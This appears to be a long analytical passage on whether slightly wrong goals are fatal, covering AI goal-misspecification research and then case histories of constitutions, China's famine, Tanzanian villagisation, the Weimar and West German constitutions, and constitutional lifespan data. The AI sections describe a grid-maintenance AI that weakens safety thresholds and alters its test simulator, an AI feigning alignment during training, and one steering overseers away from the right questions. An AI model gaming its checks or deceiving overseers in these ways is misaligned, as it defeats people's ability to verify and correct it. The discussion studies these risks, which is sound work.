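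The effect can be strong when large discrepancies are more common and go along with low competence, for instance because the weakest candidates cheat the most. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal averages 1 over all cases. If the chance of a discrepancy greater than *x* is 1/*x*², selecting scores above 100 reduces that average to about 0.0001, so the civil service would have done better to hire at random.

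This second case is a single constructed example. Oddly, the way it links goal and discrepancy makes the goal collapse faster when extreme discrepancies are rarer. Majka and El-Mhamdi admit that in practice people observe neither the goal nor the discrepancy directly. Still, their results rule out the claim that pursuing an imperfect measure hard enough always ruins what it measures.

### Small errors that do ruin everything

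The food planner's small errors did little harm because a slight change in the weights changed the plan only slightly. In other situations, a slight change in the weights can switch the plan from one extreme to another.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a case with three states. A common state is worth 0, an unpleasant step that leads to the goal is worth −1, and the goal is worth a large amount. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and usually has to wait a long time for another chance to reach it.

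Suppose a foreign ministry wants peace treaties. Each treaty is worth 100 points, each day of negotiation subtracts 1 point, and on any idle day there is a 1% chance that talks can begin. If the diplomats negotiate for one day and sign the next, a cycle takes 102 days on average, including idle days, and yields about 0.97 points a day. But the ministry mistakenly credits each day of talks with 5 points, a twentieth of the value of a treaty, instead of subtracting 1. Under this scoring, signing treaties earns about 1.03 points a day, while talking forever earns 5. A diplomat who maximises the score will never sign, and the true result is −1 point every day, the worst possible.

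Marklund and colleagues think AI systems could easily learn goals with this defect from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, an AI assistant may conclude she loves vegetables. They prove that a common way of learning goals from choices can confuse means with ends and, in their example, lead to the worst outcome. They haven't proved that real environments work like the example, but they expect trouble wherever the real goal is rarely within reach and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

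*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a much broader claim about goals defined only by outcomes. Its example is an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software, with the goal of reducing outages while passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. An incompetent AI would be harmless here because nobody would accept its code. Engineers could patch this loophole once they found it, but the paper argues that there are too many others to list in advance.

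By the main theorem, a safe goal must contain at least *D* ÷ *p* bits of information about people's preferences. Here *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over the situations the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. With invented figures, if *D* is 4 bits and *p* is one in a billion, the goal needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic numbers to be far larger. Describing one complete outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, since most will turn out to be unattainable.

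The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. But people who know that a blackout in Leeds is bad can guess that one in Bradford is bad too. An extension of the theorem sorts outcomes into groups whose members are all equally good. The paper argues that this grouping helps little, but its argument assumes that an agent that can't reach one member of a group can't reach any other. That is hard to believe for a broad group such as "the lights stay on".

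"Catastrophe" also has a technical meaning in the paper. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between what a capable agent would achieve by pursuing a random goal and what an untrained agent would achieve, so it need not involve mass death. The theorem covers only goals that people fix in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited agent with an imperfect goal can do better than the untrained one, and they leave open whether continually updating the goal would keep a more capable agent safe.

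### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace, who compared AI systems with corporations, has also questioned whether a slightly wrong goal is usually fatal. She says that in the standard examples the goal leaves out an entire value, such as consciousness, much as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many pictures of faces makes subtler mistakes, and the faces it produces mostly look like faces. She expects an AI that learns values from examples to make similarly mild errors.

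One reader answered that a maximiser would look for mistakes in the learned values and exploit them. The face comparison does leave this out, because drawing a typical face is easier to get right than searching all possible images for the one a face detector rates highest, which may not look like a face at all.

Grace's other objection is that if AI becomes a large part of a world in which people can still modify it, rather than suddenly taking over, the outcome depends on whether they correct its values faster than its influence grows. Laws and social norms already restrain companies and politicians whose aims differ from humanity's. She finds even this situation alarming, but doesn't think imperfect AI would obviously make it worse.

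A reviewer of the debate argued that the two sides were often answering different questions. Fragility is how much disturbing a particular part of the system changes the final outcome. Estimating it requires specifying the disturbance and what happens afterwards. Setting loose a superintelligence that maximises a flawed goal differs from giving the same goal to a system that optimises mildly or that a well-organised society supervises.

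The food and medicine table shows this. Moving one percentage point of weight away from an even split loses almost no value, but moving the last point from medicine to food loses all of it. Another commentator added that "slightly wrong" needs a definition of distance, because two goals that seem close to a person may be far apart in the way an AI represents the world.

### If small differences are fatal, people should fear each other

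In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong goal and the right one may rank familiar options similarly. But an extreme optimiser searches far beyond those options, and once the rankings diverge, the option that scores highest on the wrong goal may be no better for people than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight because it still needs to explain when and why the rankings diverge. Losing the correlation is not enough to cause a large loss, since the goal kept rising in the bell-curve example.

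He then asks why the argument should stop at machines, since people's values differ too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with life in a machine that supplied pleasant illusions. Yudkowsky offered both as examples of worthless futures. Two classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might want to fill the universe with different things if they define happiness slightly differently. Negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, might prefer an empty universe. Two complete egoists, Bob and Sally, each want good things for themselves.

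These people may get along well because their principles agree about ordinary cases. Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through a city centre and then run to opposite ends of the map. If small differences are fatal under extreme optimisation, each person should fear having nearly anyone else as an all-powerful ruler, and even her own future self, since she might change her mind after reading a book.

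Yudkowsky could reply that people's values would converge if they reflected on them, which is part of the hope behind his coherent extrapolated volition. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended, and notes that Yudkowsky doubts reflection would lead an AI to human values. Nothing reveals a mistaken value the way failed predictions reveal a mistaken belief.

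Carlsmith thinks many people would use unlimited power far better than a machine that maximises paperclips would. But he is troubled by the assumption that some agent will become dictator of everything and then optimise as hard as it can. People have always lived together without identical values. They rely partly on checks and balances, so they don't have to find out what each of them would do as a dictator. This is close to Madison's view, and it makes the distribution of power at least as important as the accuracy of anyone's goals.

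Having many rulers doesn't solve the problem by itself, though. If one AI wants staples and another wants drawing pins, they may trade or fight and still leave nothing that people care about. Carlsmith thinks agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but don't need to rule. Someone who opposes a singleton therefore has to show that such agents will keep a share of power.

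A reader of the essay objected to the idea that every powerful newcomer with different values makes existing people worse off. If that were true, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, because each baby reduces their share of power and will grow up with its own values. The reader doubted that a person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, because people gain from living alongside others who want different things, as long as those others trade with them and obey the same laws. The reader conceded that warlike AIs, or AIs that united against humanity, could be exceptions.

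### Does a safe AI need human values?

In a 2025 essay on how human-like the motives of a safe AI must be, Carlsmith grants much of the case for fragility. He accepts that if an AI has long-term goals that aren't exactly right and optimises them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He also thinks current methods of training would probably produce goals that are strange enough to have this effect. (He was about to join Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and says he speaks only for himself.)

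Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which people could trust to run the future without any further say from them, from a "corrigible" one, which is somehow safe even though its values aren't exactly right. A sovereign has to have the right values because nobody can correct it later. But Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should be trying to build a sovereign. He would settle for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive its overseers, resist being shut down or seize power. He points out that even a perfectly benevolent sovereign would take over the world, which is one of the things he wants to avoid.

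He expects this aim to tolerate more error because the important motives concern actions rather than the distant future. An AI can have odd reasons for refusing to seize power and still refuse whenever it has the chance. He compares such an AI to an image classifier that recognises cats by peculiar features and makes mistakes no person would make, but is reliable enough to use. The 2026 theorem about goals and catastrophe applies only to goals defined in terms of outcomes, so it doesn't contradict him.

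He also thinks AI systems may turn out less alien than Yudkowsky expects. They learn from human writing early on, so they have concepts such as honesty before developers train them to behave honestly. Early humans, by contrast, couldn't have evolved the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that prohibitions solve the problem. An AI with any long-term ambitions may look for the nearest strategy its prohibitions don't rule out. One that would never lie to its overseers might make sure they never asked the right question. If so, a gap in the list of prohibitions could do as much harm as a gap in the list of values. An AI might also pretend to share its developers' aims during training, and strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in new situations. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to depend on such motives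 in machines smarter than people. If developers do so anyway, he wants them to use the early systems to make later ones safer and to stop depending on such motives as soon as they can.

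## Case histories of designed institutions

The theorems about incomplete goals assume that a robot keeps pursuing whatever its designers wrote down. Institutions can depart from their designers' goals because the people who live under a rule find their own uses for it. *Against Design* (Devins, Koppl and colleagues, 2015) builds on this observation to make the fullest argument that nobody can design an institution to produce chosen results. People can plan an institution in as much detail as they like, but they can't control what others will do with the plan. Devins, Koppl and colleagues say they are describing the world and not objecting to planning as such.

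### Uses nobody listed

The argument relies on the idea of an affordance, which is a use that a thing makes possible. A screwdriver affords driving screws, but also opening paint tins and propping up a window. Laws have affordances too. A legislature that bans alcohol means to stop people drinking, but the ban also creates a profitable trade for bootleggers. The bootleggers in turn make possible other new things to exploit, such as a market for bribes.

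Devins and colleagues call the uses of a law that lie one step away from the present the "adjacent possible". Similarly, in biology, a trait that was useless in one environment can turn out to be useful in another. Each new use of a law changes the surroundings in which people look for the next one, so the list of possible uses is never complete. Even a designer who had a complete list of the circumstances that might affect a constitution would have no logical way to tell which would matter.

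Devins and colleagues go further than Friedrich Hayek, whose work they build on. Hayek distinguished organisations, which somebody plans for a known purpose, from spontaneous orders such as markets, which arise as people adjust to one another. He thought central planning of an economy was bound to fail because no planner could have the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. But he thought people could deliberately create legal rules, such as protections for private property, and that good rules would let a beneficial spontaneous order grow. The economist James Buchanan likewise believed that people could choose their rules. Devins and colleagues think this distinction is an illusion. Lawyers, judges, officials and companies adapt to a legal rule just as traders adapt to a price, so a planned legal system soon becomes a spontaneous order.

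If Devins and colleagues are right, opponents of central planning can't use the argument selectively. Deregulation is also a plan with unforeseeable effects, as is a libertarian society deduced from a single principle about property. Devins and colleagues accept that their reasoning applies to their own proposals, and that any detailed alternative they offered would be one more design. They recommend growing institutions through trial and adaptation. They think many people will notice changed circumstances sooner than a few experts, such as the nine justices who interpret one constitution for more than 300 million people. This gives them a reason to distrust a singleton.

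Nobody can list every use, but it doesn't follow that design is impossible. A locksmith can't list every tool a burglar might try, yet locks prevent many burglaries. A designer needs some confidence that the worst uses are difficult, and a way to respond to the others. Unforeseen uses also aren't necessarily bad, as Devins and colleagues' main example shows.

### From civil rights to drug law

The United States Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Early in the twentieth century, the Supreme Court read this Commerce Clause narrowly and struck down federal laws on matters such as child labour. It abandoned this reading in the 1930s, under pressure from President Franklin Roosevelt. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court let Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grew for his own use, because many such farmers could together affect the national market.

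In 1964, Congress also used its power over interstate commerce to ban racial discrimination by private businesses. The Supreme Court had held in 1883 that Congress could enforce the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection only against states, so Congress collected evidence that segregation discouraged black Americans from travelling and spending money. The Court accepted this reasoning even for a barbecue restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, that did little business across state lines. The Court asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that many such restaurants, taken together, substantially affected interstate commerce.

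Six years later, Congress relied on the commerce power again to pass the Controlled Substances Act, the foundation of modern federal drug law. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held that the act applied even to a patient who grew marijuana at home for medical use.

Black Americans bore most of the burden of these laws. Devins and colleagues cite a 2013 study by the American Civil Liberties Union, which found that black people were 3.73 times as likely as white people to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates. A 1986 federal law set a five-year minimum sentence for possessing five grams of crack cocaine, but required 500 grams of powder cocaine for the same sentence. Congress wanted to catch major traffickers, but the law caught low-level dealers and users instead, because they usually cook crack from powder themselves. Police also found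 it easier to make arrests in the street markets of poor neighbourhoods than in wealthier people's homes, which the Constitution protects more strongly against searches. Devins and colleagues accept that some officers were racist, but argue that much of the disparity emerged from the separate decisions of people pursuing their own goals.

The example shows that a clause can serve purposes its drafters never considered. It shows less convincingly that civil rights law made the drug war possible. In *Raich*, the Court relied particularly on *Wickard*, which was decided 22 years before the Civil Rights Act, so it might well have reached the same result if Congress had never touched segregation. Congress had also been restricting narcotics through its power to tax since 1914. The years that people spent in prison can't be given back, but the law could still be corrected. Congress partly corrected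 it in 2010, after 24 years, by reducing the ratio between the two forms of cocaine from 100:1 to 18:1.

Their second example challenges Madison's expectation that rival branches of government would restrain each other. When the courts strengthened the procedural rights of people accused of crimes, legislators responded with broader and more detailed criminal laws. Prosecutors could then threaten long mandatory sentences that few defendants would risk by going to trial. About 95% of federal defendants came to plead guilty, so they never had the trial at which many of those rights would have helped them. The branches fought each other, as Madison had hoped, but the government as a whole gained power over the individual. This history doesn't show that one branch absorbed the powers of the others, which was Madison's worst fear.

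Drift of this kind is far from ruin, and Devins and colleagues don't claim that every constitution ends in ruin. They write of the American constitution's "gradual failure" and say that attempts to engineer institutions always fall apart in the long run. But they begin by acknowledging the "stunning historical success of constitutional design in the Western world", and they credit the rule of law with unprecedented freedom and prosperity.

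### Clauses that last

Steven Calabresi, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues in *Friedrich A. Hayek, the U.S. Constitution, and Institutional Design* (2016) that the Constitution's specific provisions still work as written. Each state sends two senators to Congress, the president must be at least 35, and it takes two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Calabresi particularly admires the electoral calendar. A popular movement that wants full control has to win elections held two years apart, in districts, in states and in the nation as a whole, which filters out passing enthusiasms. He accepts that the Commerce Clause and the guarantees of free speech and due process have developed in ways nobody planned, but he thinks these are the wrong clauses to judge the design by, because the framers worded them loosely and left later generations to interpret them.

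Calabresi also corrects the account of Hayek by pointing out that planned and spontaneous orders usually contain each other. For example, a car company is a planned organisation inside an unplanned market, and Hayek himself allowed that a spontaneous order could rest on rules somebody had designed. But Calabresi claims too much when he credits the constitution with a large part of America's wealth and military power. A continent's worth of land and resources surely helped, and he doesn't try to separate the causes.

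Levinson, whose criticisms of American institutions Vermeule answered, also defended the possibility of design in *On the Inevitability of “Constitutional Design”* (2016). He couldn't believe that anyone really thought all design impossible, and he too cited the two-senators rule, his standard example of what he calls the Constitution of Settlement. Pozen (2020) explains that this consists of the clear provisions that people take for granted because there is little room to reinterpret them, whereas people argue endlessly about the Constitution of Conversation. A clear provision can still be a bad one, and its clarity makes any defect harder for later generations to interpret away.

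In their rejoinder, *Still against design* (2016), Devins and colleagues concede that clauses may last for centuries, but say that how people use them changes. Alexander Hamilton expected the Senate to calm the spirit of faction, yet the two-senators rule now helps small states obtain more than their share of federal spending. In the paper's account, the rule now does the opposite of what its defenders promised.

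This answer defends the thesis by weakening it. Every rule that lasts long enough will have some effect its designers didn't intend, so no surviving clause could count against the thesis. Judging whether a constitution will end in catastrophe requires looking at particular effects. The rule that a president's term ends after four years has many side effects, including very long election campaigns, but it still gives the country a regular opportunity to replace its ruler, which is the effect that matters most for correcting mistakes.

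The economist Vernon Smith was more sympathetic to the article. In *Design Is the Source of Variation; Selection Is the Filter* (2016), he argues that inventors can only propose designs, and other people's choices determine which ones survive. Henry Ford's cheap Model T competed with steam cars, electric cars and other petrol cars, and buyers chose it. The process depends on the freedom to fail. Smith is writing about markets, and selection works much less well for constitutions, because a country can try only one at a time and its people can't return it as they could a product.

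### The decisions a design leaves open

Reich (2016), in *Incomplete Designs*, takes a middle position. He was a lawyer at the US Department of Justice when he wrote it, but he speaks only for himself. He observes that reformers usually assume somebody will carry out their reforms competently, even when the reforms exist because officials are incompetent or biased. He calls a design incomplete when it leaves decisions about implementation to later decision-makers, as nearly all designs do.

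An international treaty on consular relations protects foreigners from local prejudice by giving them certain rights when the police arrest them. American state and local governments often have to reform their own procedures to honour those rights, but they have repeatedly failed to do so because they see little benefit in protecting foreigners. The treaty was needed because of this indifference, yet its designers relied on the same governments to carry it out.

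Reich suggests two remedies. Designers can choose who will make the remaining decisions, for example by having Congress or the White House reform an agency whose own staff would resist. Or they can add rules that help those people decide better, such as requiring a constitutional convention to debate at length and reach a supermajority. Neither remedy always works. Treaty drafters can't choose which official in each country will carry out the treaty, and extra rules create more decisions that people may get wrong. Some designs are circular and can't be saved, because they would work only if the institutions they are meant to create already existed.

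Still, Reich thinks the problems are generally solvable, and that giving up design isn't an option because every law gives authority to someone. He supports this with examples, not a count of successes. His most useful point about doom is that designers rarely have only one attempt. He gives the example of the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, under which American courts deferred to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Supreme Court could refine the doctrine, he notes, if it hadn't got it right the first time. In 2024, the Court abandoned it. People disagree about whether that was an improvement, but it shows that a court can revisit a rule it designed forty years earlier.

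### China's grain quotas

Some designs have had far worse results than drift. Between 1959 and 1961, somewhere between 16.5 million and 45 million people died of famine in rural China, where the government centrally planned the collection and distribution of grain. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared investigated how it happened in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (2015).

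The harvest of 1959 was poor, with national output about 15% below the previous year's, but the countryside kept enough grain on average to avoid a severe famine. Death rates varied greatly between regions and were higher in those that produced more food per person. In other years, places with more food had fewer deaths, as one would expect.

Meng, Qian and Yared explain the reversal by how the government set grain quotas. It could not collect reliable harvest reports and respond to them in time, partly because local officials had reasons to misreport, so it based the quotas on past production. The quotas were also progressive, meaning more productive regions had to hand over a larger share of what the government expected them to grow. In a normal year this left rural people in different regions with similar amounts of food.

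In a hypothetical bad year, two equally populous regions each need 75 units of grain to keep their people alive, and the planners mean to leave each region 100.

| | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Fixed quota | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest, 15% lower | 170 | 102 |
| Grain left after the quota | 70 | 82 |

A 15% shortfall reduces the harvest by 30 units in the fertile region and by 18 in the poor one, but each region's quota stays the same. The average left over is 76 units, just enough for everyone to live, but the fertile region is 5 units short. If the planners had collected the same 120 units in total but adjusted each region's quota to its harvest, nobody would have starved.

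To test this explanation, the three economists compared provincial records of grain output and deaths in the famine years with those from other years. Because officials had falsified many records at the time, they also estimated food production from natural conditions such as the weather, and used the 1990 census, where unusually few survivors born in a particular place and year points to severe famine there. They found the same pattern in these data. They calculate that the inflexible, progressive quotas account for about 32–43% of the deaths.

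That is an enormous number of deaths from one administrative rule, but the estimate attributes more than half of the total to other causes. Historians have also blamed the state for moving farm workers to steelmaking and dam building, the wasteful communal kitchens, and inflated harvest reports that encouraged the state to take too much. The estimate also depends on a model of how quotas and food supplies would have changed under a more flexible policy, which nobody could observe.

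A fixed quota needn't be fatal if people can complain about it. In July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong criticising the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid collectivisation and industrialisation to which these policies belonged. Mao dismissed him and started a campaign against others who might share his doubts, which gave local officials a strong reason to keep quiet about hunger. China went on exporting grain in 1959 and 1960. In 1961 the government cut its collections and began to import grain on a large scale, so correction had been possible, but it came too late for millions of people.

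All three conditions that turn a flaw into a catastrophe were therefore present. The quotas determined whether people ate, those who noticed the danger couldn't safely say so, and foreign grain arrived only after the government decided to buy it. The planners' ignorance of the harvest was an ordinary human failing, but planning grain supplies did not require the power to punish people who knew better.

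### Tanzania's planned villages

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that the most destructive state schemes combine four elements. The first is the simplification of nature and society so that officials can count, map and tax them. The second is what he calls high modernism, an exaggerated confidence that experts can redesign society by scientific principles. The third is an authoritarian government willing to use force to carry out the design, and the fourth is a civil society too weak to resist. Simplification alone is harmless and often useful, since a state needs to know where people live before it can vaccinate them.

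One of his main cases is Tanzania, where President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farming families to move into villages so they could share tractors, schools, clinics and clean water. Nyerere insisted at first that the move should be voluntary, but too few people joined, and in 1973 he made it compulsory. By 1976, officials had relocated at least 5 million people, and in some places they burned houses to stop the owners returning.

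Officials often chose sites near roads, where they could easily reach and supervise the villagers. According to Scott, about 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming, and many families had to walk a long way to usable fields. Much of the farmers' knowledge also lost its value, because knowing which plot floods or which crop survives a dry year applies to particular land. Scott's argument here resembles Oakeshott's about practical knowledge. Farm production fell, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of food. Both the resettlement and drought contributed to the shortage.

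Tanzania fits the first three elements better than the fourth. Scott regards its government as a relatively weak and mild example of authoritarian high modernism. It moved people by force but did not use the methods of Stalin or Mao against those who resisted, and villagers evaded orders or drifted back to their land. Imported food helped make up the shortage. The scheme failed badly and damaged millions of lives, but it did not kill people on the scale of the Chinese famine. Its planners were as sure of themselves as many who presided over mass death, so the difference in outcome is hard to attribute to the quality of the design. Outside help and limits on what the state would do to people seem to have mattered more.

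Scott's four elements overlap with the condition that nobody can correct the flaw in time. High modernists don't expect to learn anything from farmers, an authoritarian government can ignore objections, and a weak civil society can't organise opposition. But the elements aren't necessary for mass death. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, which the British government made worse by its reluctance to interfere with the grain trade. A government's belief that markets will supply food can be as dangerous as a plan to supply it if the people starving have no power over the government.

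### A constitution written against a failed one

West Germany is a more hopeful case, because the people who wrote its constitution had seen the previous one fail. The Weimar constitution of 1919 created a democracy with an elected president, who could suspend civil rights and govern by decree in an emergency under Article 48. The first president, Friedrich Ebert, used this power more than a hundred times, often to defend the republic against uprisings and economic collapse. From 1930, under Paul von Hindenburg, chancellors without a parliamentary majority relied on it routinely to govern. In February 1933, four weeks after Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor, an emergency decree abolished the main civil liberties. Article 48 is an excellent example of what Devins and colleagues describe, a clause that outlived its purpose, and in this case the result was catastrophic.

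In 1948 and 1949, a council of 65 voting members met in Bonn to write a replacement, which they called the Basic Law because they expected it to be temporary. They answered several of Weimar's defects directly:

| Weimar constitution | What went wrong | Basic Law |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament could dismiss a chancellor without choosing another | From July 1932, Nazis and Communists together held a majority that could bring down any government but not form one | Parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor |
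| The president could rule by emergency decree | Decrees replaced legislation, then destroyed civil liberties | The president has mainly ceremonial duties and no such power |
| A two-thirds majority could change anything | In March 1933, parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it | No majority may abolish human dignity, democracy or the federal system |

The council also made basic rights binding on the legislature and provided for a constitutional court to enforce them. The court can ban parties that seek to destroy the democratic order. It banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

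The case is hard to reconcile with the inheritance premise. Some of the council's members, including Paul Löbe and Helene Weber, had sat in the assembly that wrote the Weimar constitution. Thirty years later they were still fallible, but they had learned from its failure. People can improve on an earlier design without being better themselves, provided they survive its failure and can find out what caused it. In this case they learned only after tens of millions of people had died, many of them not German, which is not a satisfactory way to correct a constitution.

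The rule about replacing a chancellor has had some visible effect. In 1972, the opposition leader Rainer Barzel tried to unseat Willy Brandt and fell two votes short. In 1982, parliament replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl in a single vote, with no gap between governments. But people have also used these provisions in unexpected ways. It later emerged that East Germany's secret police had paid at least one opposition deputy to withhold his vote from Barzel. And because a chancellor who loses a confidence vote can ask for new elections, Kohl deliberately lost one in December 1982 although he had a majority. The constitution's drafters had wanted to make early elections difficult, but the constitutional court allowed the manoeuvre, and it did the country no great harm.

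The success of West German democracy doesn't prove that these clauses caused it. The country also had fast economic growth, American aid, allied troops on its soil and a population that had seen where dictatorship led. The Weimar republic faced hyperinflation, the Depression and powerful elites who wanted it gone, and some historians doubt that better clauses would have saved it. The Basic Law has never been tested by a parliamentary majority that wanted to abolish democracy. Still, the Basic Law closed several routes to dictatorship that the Nazis had taken, and no later government has found another.

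### Popper's case for small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper drew a general policy from disasters like these while they were still happening. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he distinguished utopian engineering, which rebuilds everything to match a blueprint of an ideal society, from piecemeal engineering, which tries to find and remove the worst existing evils one at a time.

Popper had several reasons for preferring to reform one institution at a time. People can agree that hunger or unemployment is bad more easily than they can agree on the ideal society. If a single reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can adjust it. They can also learn from it, whereas someone who changes a hundred things at once can't tell which of them caused the result. Rebuilding a whole society requires a strong central government that will upset many people, so its rulers will have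 to suppress complaints. Some complaints will be trivial and others will be the only sign that the plan is failing, but suppression will make it hard for the rulers to tell them apart. Popper published this argument in 1945, and it fairly describes China in 1959.

Popper accepts that people are flawed but denies that this dooms what they build, because they can learn from small mistakes. His argument also explains why a singleton would be dangerous even with intelligent and well-meaning rulers, unless they had some way to hear and act on criticism. CEV, Yudkowsky's scheme for extrapolating humanity's wishes, would fall between Popper's two types. Unlike a utopian planner, its programmers would leave the ideal open, but they would put everybody under the system at once.

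Small steps have their own difficulties. Vermeule showed that two defects may offset each other, so removing one could make matters worse. Some changes also can't happen gradually. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in September 1967, all its drivers had to change on the same night. Popper didn't want to rule out large reforms, and he later wrote in *The Poverty of Historicism* that changing a constitution could count as piecemeal engineering. The Basic Law qualifies by that standard, since its drafters aimed at known evils even though they replaced the whole document. But a label that covers both minor adjustments and new constitutions gives reformers little guidance about how large a step is safe.

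Whether people can later undo the step might be a better guide, since Popper's method works only if they survive each mistake and recognise it.

### What chosen cases can show

Each of these histories shows how a design can fail, or how people can learn from a failure and correct it. A quota that can't be adjusted to the harvest can starve the most productive region. A party can use emergency powers to abolish the democracy they were meant to protect, and the survivors can write a constitution that makes that harder to do again.

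The cases don't show how often designs end badly, because the people who wrote about them chose them for their outcomes. Suppose a historian finds five disasters, all with Scott's four elements. That is a failure rate of 50% if only ten governments have ever combined those elements, but 1% if 500 have. To find out which is closer to the truth, the historian would have to search just as carefully for schemes that had all four elements and ended quietly. Those are harder to find, because they leave fewer records and fewer people write about them.

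The same difficulty affects the dispute over the American constitution. Devins and colleagues chose clauses whose meaning had changed and Calabresi chose clauses whose meaning had not, so their choices made their conclusions likely. Meng, Qian and Yared compared places where many people died with places where few did, under the same government and in the same years. Their comparison gives much stronger evidence about what caused the deaths, but it doesn't show how many other grain-rationing systems led to famine. Britain rationed food during and after the Second World War without a famine. Estimating how often designed institutions fail requires a list of cases compiled without regard to how they ended, such as every national constitution since 1789.

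## How often constitutions, states and hazardous technologies fail

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) recorded when independent countries since 1789 adopted each of their constitutions and when they replaced or suspended it. The list has more than 900 cases and gives a constitution that lasted a few months the same weight as the American one.

### How long constitutions last

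Elkins and colleagues found that only half of all constitutions last longer than 19 years. An earlier paper of theirs, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, gives a mean of 17 years. A few countries account for many of the shortest-lived constitutions. Haiti and the Dominican Republic have each had dozens, and the blogger who wrote *Book Review* suspects that the average would be at least a bit longer without them.

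The risk of replacement also changes with age. In I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins compares constitutions with Norwegian couples. About 1 in 1,000 couples divorces in each of the first one or two years. Among couples who married in 1980, the yearly rate climbed to 22 in 1,000 by the sixth year and then gradually declined. The risk for a constitution peaks later, at about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen, and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty.

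These rates are too low to fit the 19-year figure. Even if the risk stayed at its peak every year, half of all constitutions would still be in force after 25 years. Losing half in 19 years would require an average risk of about 3.6% a year. Elkins's curve may describe a constitution in typical circumstances and leave out the extra risk in the most turbulent countries.

A constitution's risk of failure declines after its fifteenth year, whereas it should keep rising if design errors built up until they destroyed the constitution. The decline may occur because judges and politicians learn to work with the text, or because the weakest constitutions fail first, which would lower the average risk among the rest even if none became safer. A pessimist could point out that 2% a year is still a lot. If the risk fell no further, a fifty-year-old constitution would have only a 36% chance of reaching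 a hundred.

In the conclusion of *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins and colleagues single out three design features that help a constitution last, which are flexibility, inclusion and specificity. A flexible constitution is easy to amend, so people can fix a bad clause without replacing the whole document. An inclusive one has the support of many groups, who have reason to defend it against a president who wants to be rid of it. A specific one is detailed, and people who bargain over details settle some of their disputes in advance and lose more if the bargain collapses. The benefit of specificity is surprising, because Americans often praise their own constitution for being short. India's constitution, one of the longest in the world, has been in force since 1950, and the country's parliament has amended it more than a hundred times.

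This is some evidence against the claim by Devins and colleagues that nobody can design an institution to produce chosen results, since survival is a result and designers seem to have some influence over it. But the evidence is correlational. Countries whose factions can negotiate and agree on a long, detailed text may already have been more stable, and statistical controls for wealth or past instability can only partly remove that difference.

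Many constitutions also end for reasons that have little to do with drafting errors. In a 2007 draft of the lifespan paper, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton treat the ambition of the executive as a principal threat, and find that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions. A president who has reached the term limit, for example, can have a new constitution written that allows another term. Madison would probably have blamed the design of the old constitution for letting the president do this.

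### A new constitution can be a repair

Sweden replaced its 1809 constitution in 1974, and Switzerland replaced its 1874 one in 1999, both without any deaths. Spain adopted its 1978 constitution to complete its exit from Franco's dictatorship. Other constitutions have ended in coups and civil wars. A figure for the typical lifespan combines all of these cases, so it can't show how many replacements involved mass violence. Researchers would have to match the list of endings against records of wars, massacres and famines, and decide in each case whether the violence caused the change, followed from it or coincided with it.

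Constitutions can also survive catastrophes, so their lifespans don't reliably show how well a country is governed. China's 1954 constitution stayed in force through the famine of 1959–1961 and until 1975. The Nazis never formally repealed the Weimar constitution.

The 19-year figure is good evidence that designed constitutions are rarely as permanent as their drafters hope, but it is weak evidence of doom, because countries generally outlive their constitutions. France, for example, has had more than a dozen since 1791.

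### States grow more fragile for two centuries

Marten Scheffer, an ecologist at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, led a team that asked the same question about whole states. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) analyses the lifespans of premodern states. Its sample covers 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

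The team used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers apply to deaths and engineers to machine failures, to estimate a state's risk of ending at each age. An earlier study of 42 empires had found the same risk at every age, according to the website Resilience. In their larger sample, Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They got similar results from Seshat, a historical database with 291 polities.

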